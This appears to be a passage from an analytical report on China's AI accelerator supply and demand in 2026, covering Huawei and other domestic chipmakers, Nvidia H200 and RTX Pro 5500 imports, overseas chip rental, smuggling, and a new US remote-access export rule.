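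That leaves no room for the 950DT, but Huawei may not have expected to sell many in 2026. Xu said in the autumn that 950DT SuperPoDs were still in testing, with large-scale supply due at the end of the year or early in 2027. This makes the forecast easier to reconcile with Epoch's figures than the 950DT's price alone would suggest. But Xu also said few 950PRs had reached the market so far, so 750,000 by the end of December looks doubtful.

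### The other Chinese suppliers

IDC's market shares imply that the next four suppliers together shipped about 380,000 accelerators in the first half, two-thirds as many as Huawei. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7% of the market, or about 140,000 chips. Cambricon had 5%, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more chips than a year earlier.

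T-Head and Kunlunxin have an advantage because their parent companies run large cloud services and can install the chips themselves, while Cambricon has to win outside customers. Cambricon's main new chip, the 690, began mass production in early 2026, according to a brokerage report cited by 观察者网. The brokerage puts its FP16 performance at more than 0.7 petaflops, slightly below the Ascend 910C, and its memory at 196 gigabytes of HBM3. Reuters' sources say the chip has not yet been officially released, so early production may have been small.

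Huawei is ByteDance's largest supplier of AI chips, followed by Cambricon and then Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Shanghai company. In June Reuters reported that Iluvatar would deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, mostly for inference to serve the growing number of people using ByteDance's Doubao chatbot. By September the figure was 100,000, and Iluvatar was handing over chips it had meant to keep for itself. If the ranking is by number of chips, Cambricon must be supplying ByteDance with more than 100,000, or about half of what Cambricon would produce in a year at its first-half rate.

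Biren is growing much faster but is still small. Its revenue rose nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half, according to *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026). The headline wrongly applies that growth to all Chinese AI chips. Biren started from about $9 million, and its new total is about 3% of what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in half a year. Reports of IDC's figures don't give a share for Biren or for Moore Threads, which also makes gaming graphics cards.

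Having many suppliers keeps buyers from depending on Huawei, but total supply doesn't grow in proportion to the number of companies, because most of them need the same SMIC production lines and the same scarce memory. For example, the memory in one Cambricon 690 would be enough for two Huawei 950DTs of the smaller version. If ByteDance moves an order from Huawei to Cambricon, China may get a different mix of chips but no more computing power.

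### How much computing power Chinese companies want

One way to estimate demand is from the reported licences for ten companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Together they cover 750,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 880,000 that Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. But the licences set only a maximum, and a company may ask for permission to buy more than it needs. Nvidia sold only part of what its licences allowed, but Beijing was holding back purchases, so low sales don't prove that demand was low.

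Chinese chipmakers together should produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If buyers wanted all of those plus the 750,000 H200s, total demand would be 1.85 million, and domestic chips would cover 59% of it. But exporters applied to send China about 3.4 million AI chips. If those applications reflected real demand and each chip was worth about one H100, total demand would be 4.5 million, and domestic chips would cover 24% of it. These two demand totals equal about 8% and 20% of Nvidia's worldwide output.

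Both totals could be too high. Some companies buy Ascends only because Beijing discourages them from buying H200s. Buyers also tend to order more than they need during a shortage, in the hope of getting enough. But the totals leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent from foreign cloud providers. Nobody outside those providers knows how much that is, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*.

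#### Spending plans

The government plans to spend about CNY2 trillion ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips, according to Gao. That averages CNY400 billion a year. If half of that went on accelerators, and 80% of the accelerator spending went to domestic products, Chinese chipmakers would receive CNY160 billion a year.

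At September's prices, that would buy about 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs or 640,000 Ascend 950DTs, which is twice the number of 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. In computing power, the range is about 300,000 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents a year. The state plan could take between a quarter and all of China's current output, before ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent spent any of their own money.

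However, spending is an unreliable guide to demand when prices are rising, because a company that spends a third more on cards that cost a third more gets no extra computing power. In the Bloomberg survey, 80% of executives said their infrastructure spending was over budget, mostly because AI projects cost so much.

#### Orders and growth

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) also puts DeepSeek's planned order at 160,000 950DTs, which would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. At September's price, the order would be worth about $6 billion, or half of Huawei's forecast AI chip revenue. DeepSeek doesn't need all the chips this year, but a single customer of its size can use up most of a new chip's early supply.

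Demand also appears to be growing quickly. Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, reaching 363,000 petaflops by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). The region attracts data centres from elsewhere in China, so national capacity has probably grown more slowly. But if national demand did quadruple in two years, domestic chip output would also have to quadruple to meet the same share of it. CFR expects domestic output to fall behind and the shortage to get worse.

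### Signs of a shortage

The clearest evidence of a shortage comes from Huawei. Xu said Ascend was still far from meeting domestic demand and urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. He also said Huawei had no plans to expand fully abroad, although it supplies a few foreign customers. Huawei is giving up sales in markets it wants to enter, which makes its claim more believable, even though sellers often boast of strong demand.

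In late September, Yu Chengdong, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said that China's advanced manufacturing capacity couldn't keep up with demand but that Huawei had enough for its current phone shipments, according to 虎嗅网. He was answering a question about how Huawei divides its advanced chips between phones and AI. Huawei evidently isn't cutting phone shipments to make more Ascend AI chips.

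*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold out of the 910C by late August, and that domestic chips still couldn't fully replace the H200. Huawei can make only as many 910Cs as its remaining foreign memory allows, so selling out isn't strong evidence of high demand on its own. But the price of a 910C card also rose, from about CNY90,000 at the start of the year to more than CNY110,000 in September, even though the chip was already a year old.

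Reuters attributed that month's price increases to the cost of high-bandwidth memory, in *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). This can't be the whole explanation. The 950PR probably doesn't use it, yet its price rose by about a third, from CNY60,000 to more than CNY80,000, compared with 22% for the 910C. The rising price of ordinary memory may account for some of the increase. Still, Huawei could hardly have raised prices this much if buyers had had a good alternative.

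Cambricon said it had not announced any price increase and told investors to rely on its official disclosures, according to 观察者网. That isn't quite a denial of the reported increases, which were in prices quoted privately to customers.

There is some evidence against a severe shortage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses in its calculations a figure of about 76% for the share of racks occupied in the Horinger New Area, a data-centre district in Inner Mongolia. The empty racks could mean that operators overestimated demand, but they could equally mean that operators are waiting for chips. The figure also isn't specific to AI.

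### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's Horinger site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This estimate comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026).

Cottier and Bye worked from satellite images. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of cooling units show roughly how much power a building can use. They found four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. Together, the buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They judged that three were running, based partly on signs of moving fans. They used Huawei's sales at the time to infer that the buildings probably contain about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

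Those chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. The American site has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than all the Ascends Huawei is expected to make in 2026. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

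The Horinger site is growing slowly. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to bring it to 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, and a fifth, with Ascend 950s, to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. China has plenty of electricity and Huawei can put up buildings, so the supply of chips is more likely to be limiting growth. About 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March went to Horinger.

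The comparison with Colossus 2 matters more for training than for inference, because a company can serve users from dozens of smaller data centres. Horinger therefore doesn't show how much of China's total demand is unmet.

### Inference and training

Chinese chips have replaced much more of Nvidia's hardware in inference than in training. Domestic suppliers had passed half of the Chinese market by July 2026, but Li noted that Nvidia still dominated frontier training. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware. By December 2026, DeepSeek was handling substantial live traffic on Ascend chips.

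The chips that Chinese suppliers can deliver are also better suited to inference than to training. ByteDance is using its Iluvatar chips mainly for Doubao, and half of the Ascends that Huawei planned for 2026 were 950PRs. Buyers have had to wait for the 950DT, which is better for training.

Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but will train on domestic ones at a higher cost if they have to.

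HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, is more optimistic. According to ServerNews, it says leading AI labs consider CUDA less important than they did two years ago. One set of DeepSeek's new tools gives this some support by letting developers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Ascend chips. But developers still have to tune their models for Ascend and check that they run reliably, which is much harder in a training run that lasts weeks.

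## How Nvidia chips kept reaching China after the ban

Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia hardware after May 2026, and Beijing let some of it in. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips between late July and late October, and three internet companies ordered another $35 billion of graphics cards. Little of this had reached mainland data centres by December. Beijing held back most of the H200s, Nvidia had not yet delivered the graphics cards, and in November the company stopped shipping its licensed chips.

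### The H200s that got through

In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, said H200 deliveries to China had begun but were very small, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

The same month, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. For inference, Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

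Those terms reflect the strengths and weaknesses of domestic chips. A quota of 200,000 H200s would be enough for about 24 training clusters as large as the one China Telecom used for Xing4.1-Preview. But those H200s would provide less than a quarter as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, so most inference would still need other chips.

The first shipments for ByteDance and Tencent did not reach the mainland. In August The Next Web reported that the two companies had been told to keep the chips in Hong Kong, according to *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Hong Kong has its own customs border with the mainland, so chips can arrive there without Beijing's import approval.

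AsiaOne attributes the figure of about 10,000 H200s for each of several large internet companies to one unnamed person. Two other people confirmed only that China had let some chips in by early November. If "several" means four or five companies, the total is 40,000 to 50,000 chips, about a quarter of the reported ceiling.

The figure from Nvidia's accounts is somewhat higher. The $2.4 billion, for the quarter that ended on 25 October, covers licensed products of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. The previous quarter's sales, less than $890 million, would add at most another 30,000. Some of these chips may still be in Hong Kong, since a sale to a Chinese customer doesn't prove that the chip crossed the border.

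### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Two people who spoke to Reuters estimated that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Together, those chips would have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the Ascend chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, and more than seven times that of Huawei's Horinger site.

A stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. In the two quarters to October, the company earned less than $3.3 billion from licensed sales to China. That would be at most $5,500 per chip, less than half of what Chinese companies paid for the much weaker H20. Nvidia therefore can't have recorded most of the stockpile as sold. It may still own the chips, because a company normally records revenue only once the customer takes control of the goods. Or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number.

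Even if the stockpile were much smaller, at only 200,000 chips, Beijing would still be keeping out several times as many H200s as it had apparently let in, while Chinese labs complained of a shortage of computing power. China's industry ministry and its main planning agency did not answer Reuters' questions about the reason.

### The RTX Pro 5500

In September Nvidia announced the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for professional workstations that complies with American export limits. On 27 September The Information reported that China's industry ministry had asked some companies how many they planned to buy and what for, and had told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. Reuters couldn't immediately confirm this, according to *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips*.

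Three weeks later Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, adds that total orders from China had passed 6 million. These orders make the report about the ministry more believable, because the companies would be unlikely to order so many cards if they expected customs to block them.

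The RTX Pro 5500 competes more directly with Chinese AI chips than the RTX 5090D V2, the card customs listed in May, does. Both use Nvidia's Blackwell technology, but the Pro 5500 has 84 gigabytes of memory instead of 24. At two bytes per parameter, it can hold a model with 42 billion parameters, compared with 12 billion for the 5090D V2. It costs almost the same as Huawei's 950PR, which sold for more than CNY80,000 (about $11,900) in September. The buyers plan to use it mainly for inference, which Beijing had wanted in July for them to run on Chinese processors.

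Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, a year earlier. Stan reports that they were hoping Washington would let them buy something better, and that this hope has since faded. Beijing's order to stop buying the card must also have put them off.

Nobody had reported a commercial delivery of the RTX Pro 5500 by early December. Nvidia had told customers to expect samples that month and deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, but warned that it couldn't guarantee to fill their orders. One source said partners might get only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, and another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027. Two sources expected Nvidia to use much of its capacity at TSMC for its Rubin chips instead.

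If the three companies received 5% to 10% of the 3 million cards they ordered, they would have 150,000 to 300,000. Huawei's 2026 target for the 950PR was 750,000. The orders probably exaggerate demand, because a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has reason to order ten times what it needs. Still, at the quoted price, the orders are worth nearly three times what Huawei expected to earn from all its AI chips in 2026.

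### Renting Nvidia computers abroad

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without importing any. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, buys the servers, and the Chinese customer sends its code and training data over the internet, then downloads the trained model. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.6 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Chinese customs officers have nothing to inspect, and the customer can use a B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China.

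Washington had already restricted purchases by the overseas branches of Chinese companies. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company is located elsewhere. The requirement, which dates from November 2023, covered chip sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, but did not stop that subsidiary from renting chips from a foreign operator.

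The market-share estimates for China leave out this rented computing power, whose total is unknown, so they understate how much Chinese AI developers still rely on Nvidia.

### Smuggling and the unofficial market

Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, without saying how many. Prices are better evidence of the trade. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than CNY6 million (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than CNY20 million (about $3 million), according to AsiaOne. One person gave both prices, and buyers may have paid less.

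The H200 server costs about CNY750,000 per chip, while Huawei was quoting a little over CNY250,000 for a 950DT card. The buyer pays about three times as much for twice the FP8 throughput and 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. Part of the difference covers the rest of the server and compensates the middlemen for their risk. The remainder suggests that some buyers highly value CUDA and hardware already proven in training.

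The price also suggests that few chips were leaving Hong Kong unofficially. If even a tenth of a 600,000-chip stockpile had crossed the border this way, sellers would have struggled to charge triple.

It can be hard to tell smuggling from renting. Nvidia sells servers to an overseas company, which can rent them to Chinese customers or secretly send them to China, and the original sale looks the same either way. One question about Megaspeed, the customer at the centre of the scandal over Jensen Huang, is which of these it did. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Alice Huang, the associate whose relationship with him came under scrutiny, reportedly helped to arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information reported in a headline that her ties to him made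 possible more than $7 billion in Nvidia sales to China.

Neither figure measures smuggled chips. According to headlines in Caixin, Singapore decided not to prosecute Alice Huang but barred her from entering the country, and American authorities said they would continue an investigation that dates to 2024.

The table gives the position in early December, or the latest report before then.

| Chips | Quantity | Status | Quality of evidence |
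|---|---|---|---|
| H200s for large internet companies | About 10,000 each for several companies | Delivered | Good that deliveries took place, weak for the number |
| H200s in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Waiting for Beijing's approval in early November | Weak: two unnamed people, and a poor fit with Nvidia's revenue |
| RTX Pro 5500 | More than 3 million ordered by three companies | Samples due in December, deliveries in 2027 | Fair: several unnamed people |
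| Chips from unofficial sellers | Unknown | Small quantities delivered | Fair: asking prices and unnamed people |
| Chips rented abroad | Unknown | In data centres outside China | Good that the practice exists, none for the total |

### The new American rules

On 16 November the Commerce Department filed a rule aimed at overseas chip rental, which took effect three days later. Officials had been working on it for some time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as overdue before it came out. The Huang scandal may have sped it up, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and helped write the rule, according to BIS (2026).

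The rule restricts the companies that supply Nvidia chips, but does not forbid Chinese companies to rent them. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson describes the rule too narrowly, as covering data centres in the embargoed countries. Its main target is data centres elsewhere that serve Chinese customers.

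"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. To calculate a chip's score, the exporter multiplies its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 does about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit is about 750 chips. For the B300, which scores highest in four-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 220 chips, or three racks.

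A data centre can still do useful work for Chinese customers below that limit. At the efficiency the Shenzhen team reached on Ascend, 750 H100s calculating in eight bits would need about seven months to pre-train a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro. That is slow for a leading lab, but the same chips would be practical for smaller models and for post-training. An operator can't get around the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

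The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. Data centres that were providing more than the limit to Chinese companies before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Any effect on Chinese labs should therefore be clearer in the spring of 2027 than it was in December. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements open to challenge.

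The rule also requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American-owned customers are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. This should make it harder to smuggle chips through those countries, though smugglers can move to other countries.

### Nvidia's halt

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the halt to licensed Hopper shipments on 17 November, the day after the Commerce Department filed the rule. The same day, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risks, according to Technopolis News.

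Kress gave no reason for the halt. Its timing suggests that the new rule caused it, but direct H200 sales to China already needed a licence, and Morrison Foerster's analysis doesn't mention any cancellation of existing licences. The halt could have happened just because the scandal had made any sale to China politically risky for Nvidia, or just because sending more chips to Hong Kong made little commercial sense while Beijing kept so many waiting there.

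Kress also said that Nvidia's revenue forecast included no licensed Hopper sales to China. Nvidia's previous forecast had also excluded Chinese data-centre sales, but the company then made $2.4 billion of them. Huang's return on 23 November doesn't appear to have restarted the shipments. Kress's statement covered only licensed Hopper products, so it didn't mean the RTX Pro 5500 was cancelled.

### Rationing or retreat

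Beijing's decisions since May have two plausible explanations. Beijing may be rationing foreign chips, letting in just enough to cover the worst shortages and reserving the rest of the market for Huawei and other domestic makers. Or it may have tried to shut Nvidia out, then retreated when domestic supply fell short.

If Beijing is rationing chips, it will probably set quotas, ask companies what they want the chips for, favour work that domestic chips do badly, and be willing to leave good chips unused. If it is retreating from its bans, it will probably grant more approvals as the shortage gets worse, including for work that domestic chips can do, and start to drop earlier bans.

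China seems to have rationed the H200. Officials reportedly limited the chip to training, planned to approve fewer than 200,000, and had let in only a fraction of those by November, while Huawei couldn't meet demand. If the government had been backing away from its restrictions, it would probably have released the chips in Hong Kong, which would have added more computing power within weeks than Huawei could in months.

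The RTX Pro 5500 is the best evidence that Beijing retreated. In May, customs put a weaker card of the same generation on its banned list, and in July Beijing wanted inference to go to Chinese chips. By late September, it was apparently ready to approve the 5500, which companies wanted mainly for inference. This change is hard to explain without the shortage of domestic chips.

But the ministry asked about quantities and uses, as an official in charge of rationing would. Approving the card also does little harm to Huawei while it can sell every chip it makes. Huawei would lose sales only if imports continued after its production had caught up with demand, and Beijing can stop them before then. Beijing also doesn't seem to have withdrawn any of its earlier restrictions, including the one on the RTX 5090D V2.

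Rationing therefore explains the pattern better than a fear of back doors does, since a government that believed Nvidia's chips could be used to spy on their users would be unlikely to reserve them for training its most important models. Beijing probably loosened the rationing in September, though, because domestic supply was falling short.

Both explanations depend on domestic chips not yet being good enough, and Chinese companies act as if they aren't. They ordered millions of units of a workstation card they may never receive, and some buyers would apparently pay several times the normal price for an H200. The card orders may reflect only the shortage, but the premium on the H200 suggests that buyers don't consider domestic chips an equal substitute, at least for training.

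The deliveries planned for early 2027 will be a better test of Beijing's intentions. If Beijing admits every RTX Pro 5500 that Nvidia can supply, for any use, the case that it is retreating will be much stronger. If it sets quotas for each company or holds the cards in Hong Kong, it is still rationing. The H200 will be less informative from now on, because Nvidia no longer ships it and Beijing only has to decide what to do with those already in Hong Kong.
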